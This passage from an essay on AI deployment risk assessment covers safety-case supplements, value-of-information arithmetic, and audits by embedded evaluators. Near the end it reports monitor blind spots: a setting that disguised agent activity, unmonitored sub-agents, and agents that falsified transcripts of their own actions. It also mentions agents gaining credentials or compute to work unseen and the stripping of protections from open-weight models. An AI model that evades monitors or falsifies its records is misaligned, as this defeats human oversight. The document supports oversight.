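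Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a model's safety case into components, such as a separate case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others and somebody has to judge the whole. The objection also applies here, since propensity and safeguards depend on both the model and the setting, and each document's author might assume the other had covered them. Railway engineers who divide safety cases require each document to list the conditions it leaves for others to meet. A supplement would need at least such a list, plus a named person who reads both documents and signs for the combined result.

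It may also be impossible to list the right changes in advance. The best available list is in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, led by the research organisation GovAI. The list concerns developers' own use of AI and overlaps with the EU Code's triggers, but it also includes changes to monitoring or permissions and evidence that a control has failed. Charnock, Williams and colleagues concede that some of these events prompt a review only after harm has occurred, and that the developer may be the only one who can see them. An expiry date helps with changes that nobody listed. If every supplement lapses after six months, an overlooked change can go unexamined for at most that long, provided the next review is more than a formality.

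### Four test cases

Suppose a developer offers its existing chatbot, with the same filter, in one more country. A complete new risk analysis would mostly repeat the old one, but the old estimate needs updating because the filter may work less well in the local language. Say the chatbot has ten million users and gains another million, who send dangerous requests as often as the rest. If the filter misses 1 per cent of these requests in the existing languages and 5 per cent in the new one, the number that get through rises by half. A test of the filter in the new language and a forecast of the number of users would provide most of the information needed for the update, and the developer could report both in a one-page supplement.

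**Network access and credentials.** Now the developer gives the same model an internet connection and passwords to a customer's servers. As with the electricity company's agent, the routes to harm are new, so this part needs a fresh analysis. Charnock and colleagues suggest examining whether the agent has only the permissions its task requires, whether it can obtain more passwords or data, and whether it can obtain computing power that would let it keep working without anyone's knowledge.

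Deciding how often to repeat the analysis is difficult. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied on a static assessment from the start of its July test. Alabi wants a reassessment at each change because a long task can create new risks as it proceeds. It is impractical for people to write a new report whenever something changes, such as an agent finding a password, but software can do some of the reassessment. Charnock and colleagues describe a Google design in which a program compares each proposed action with fixed rules and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. The supplement could require such a program and state which changes must be referred to a person.

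Refusals sometimes block people who are trying to prevent harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to use commercial models to analyse an attack on the company's systems. They had to submit real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked these because the guardrails couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff used an open-weight model on the company's own machines instead. A government's cyber defenders could have the same need, and denying them a version of a commercial model with fewer refusals may only lead them to use a model that its developer can't monitor.

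A developer assessing a version with fewer refusals has to weigh the lost safeguard against a safer group of users. Suppose one request in 100,000 from the public is dangerous and refusals stop 95 per cent of these, so one request in two million gets a harmful answer. If only one request in 100 million from vetted officials is dangerous, their version would give harmful answers 50 times less often, even with no refusals. But if one request in a million comes from somebody who has stolen an official's account and wants harmful answers, the rate rises to slightly over one in a million, about twice that of the public version. The supplement should therefore concentrate on account security and on who reads the logs. Vetting individual officials also gives no protection if the government itself decides to misuse the model, so the developer needs to assess that risk separately.

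A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer controls how the model is deployed. Forkast reports that in a May 2026 investigation, the Financial Times and Alice used a free tool to remove the protections from major open-weight models in minutes. A supplement that applies "only with the filter on" would be useless to the developer, which can't enforce that condition or withdraw the model. The decision to publish should rest on a single estimate for the model without safeguards, made before release because the developer can't recall the copies afterwards.

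That estimate should still compare the model with what attackers already have. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor, drawing on a study they took part in, reported that open models added little risk by finding software flaws automatically but a substantial amount by producing sexual images of people without their consent. The finding about software flaws shouldn't be applied to models that can now turn such flaws into working attacks. A hospital that downloads the weights can still decide to restore a filter, restrict the model's permissions and write a supplement for its own setting, though none of this affects what criminals do with their copies.

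### When a new analysis is worth its cost

Between a one-page supplement and a full study there are many possible amounts of work. Decision theorists use the value of information to choose among them. A fresh analysis is worth doing if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the result changes the decision, L is the loss avoided if it does, and C is the cost of the analysis, including delay. A study that can't change the decision has no value by this rule, however interesting its result.

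Suppose the overnight agent would save the electricity company $1 million a year, and a blackout would cost $200 million. From the base estimate and the supplement for its class, the company thinks its site is probably low-risk but might not be:

| Type of site | Probability | Blackouts per year | Expected loss per year | Savings minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 90% | 0.0005 | $100,000 | $900,000 |
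| High-risk | 10% | 0.02 | $4 million | −$3 million |

Without a study, the company would go ahead, because the average result is 0.9 × $900,000 − 0.1 × $3 million = $510,000. A study that always identified the type of site would stop the company from going ahead in 10 per cent of cases, avoiding an average net loss of $3 million each time, so it would be worth $300,000. If the study costs $150,000 and a month's delay costs about $70,000, it is worth doing. If it would miss a third of high-risk sites, its value falls to $200,000, which is less than the total cost of about $220,000, and the company should not commission it. The value falls further if competent analysts disagree so much that the company can't tell which type of site a result indicates.

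The strongest practical argument for supplements that cover a class of deployments is that companies can share the cost of a study. Charnock and colleagues report that in METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI's agents, the AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000. The electricity company shouldn't pay that for a benefit of $300,000. But if forty companies use the same agent in similar ways, and the uncertainty is about the agent rather than their individual sites, a study at that price costs each company $10,000.

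The rule also depends on whose losses count. If the company would pay only $20 million of the $200 million and its customers would bear the rest, even a high-risk site would cost the company an expected $400,000 a year, less than the agent saves. The company would use the agent whatever the study found, so the study is worth nothing to the company, although it is worth $300,000 to the company and its customers combined. Companies that decide for themselves will therefore commission too few studies.

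For catastrophes, the rule's result depends heavily on very small probabilities. For a $10 trillion loss, a study is worth $10,000 if it has a one in a billion chance of preventing the loss, and $10 million if the chance is one in a million. The company's study costs far more than the first figure and far less than the second, and the company has no data that could show which probability is closer to the truth.

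The size of the possible loss is no easier to estimate. Collman and colleagues observe that most human projects have bounded results, since even the worst bridge collapse won't kill a billion people, while AI developers themselves talk about human extinction. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion, and each tenfold increase in loss is ten times less likely. The first case adds $1 million to the expected loss. A one in 10,000 chance of losing $10 billion adds another $1 million, and so does every further step. The total therefore depends on the largest loss the analyst includes. With no upper limit, the expected loss grows indefinitely and can justify any study, including a second one to check the first.

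Analysts can still use the rule by testing it across the whole range of plausible values. If the answer is the same throughout, the uncertainty doesn't matter. If the answer changes, it is better to rely on a limit on total risk and on easy precautions, such as revoking the agent's passwords. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of limit an important political question, which governments currently leave to the AI companies.

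### Who writes and who checks

The developer, the vendor and the electricity company could divide the writing much as railway suppliers and operators divide their safety cases. An industry association could also write the supplement for a class of deployments, using the developer's test data.

| Part of the estimate | Who writes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, propensity in tests, trained refusals, theft of weights | Developer | Independent evaluators inside the developer |
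| Usual tools, safeguards and harms for a class of setting | Vendor or industry association | The sector's regulator or an independent auditor |
| Permissions, staffing and equipment at one site | The company that uses the agent | An auditor who visits the site |
| Total across deployments | Developer, and a public body for all developers | The same public body |

No one who helps write a risk estimate should be its only judge. Narayanan and Kapoor use hacking as an example. If a developer builds the best attack it can around its own model and the attack works, it has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a dangerous tool, so it has an incentive not to find out. They want outsiders to lead such tests but warn that outsiders have interests too. When they wrote, much of the evidence on biological risk came from groups with the same few funders. Customers and vendors also have a motive to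 avoid a high estimate, since it could stop a profitable project.

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments of AI developers, in which independent evaluators would work in the developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee who assesses risk. They could test live systems, question staff and read internal records. The assessments would cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, their controls and permissions, and the alignment of the models.

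Two early trials show what such access can reveal. In March 2026, a METR evaluator spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program, so the monitors would mostly ignore it. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to find without knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The evaluator also found that agents started by other agents weren't monitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood investigators planned to spend two days and needed six. They estimated that about a tenth of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed contained techniques that agents had used to falsify the record of their own actions.

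A base estimate depends on facts such as which activity reaches the monitor, since the monitor's catch rate covers only that activity. An outsider who only sends questions to the model can't discover what the monitors miss.

Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to be continuous, because monitoring and permissions change too quickly for yearly ones. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit such evaluators, but the companies can still negotiate how much the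 evaluators may see and publish.

The main difficulty is staffing, because few organisations can do this work, and those that embed staff with one developer have fewer left to test other models. Evaluators who spend years with the same developer may also become reluctant to criticise it. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them, making them wait before they take a job with the developer or a competitor, and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

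Embedded evaluators could confirm that the developer's filter works and that the developer reports its test results honestly. They would see too little of the electricity company to confirm that the night agent's traffic passes through that filter or that anyone answers an alarm at two in the morning. An auditor at the company could check both in a few days by sending planted commands and timing the response. The auditor should also look for conditions in the supplement that no customer could realistically meet. Otherwise, a developer might make the conditions so strict that every customer breaks them, then blame the customer for whatever goes wrong.
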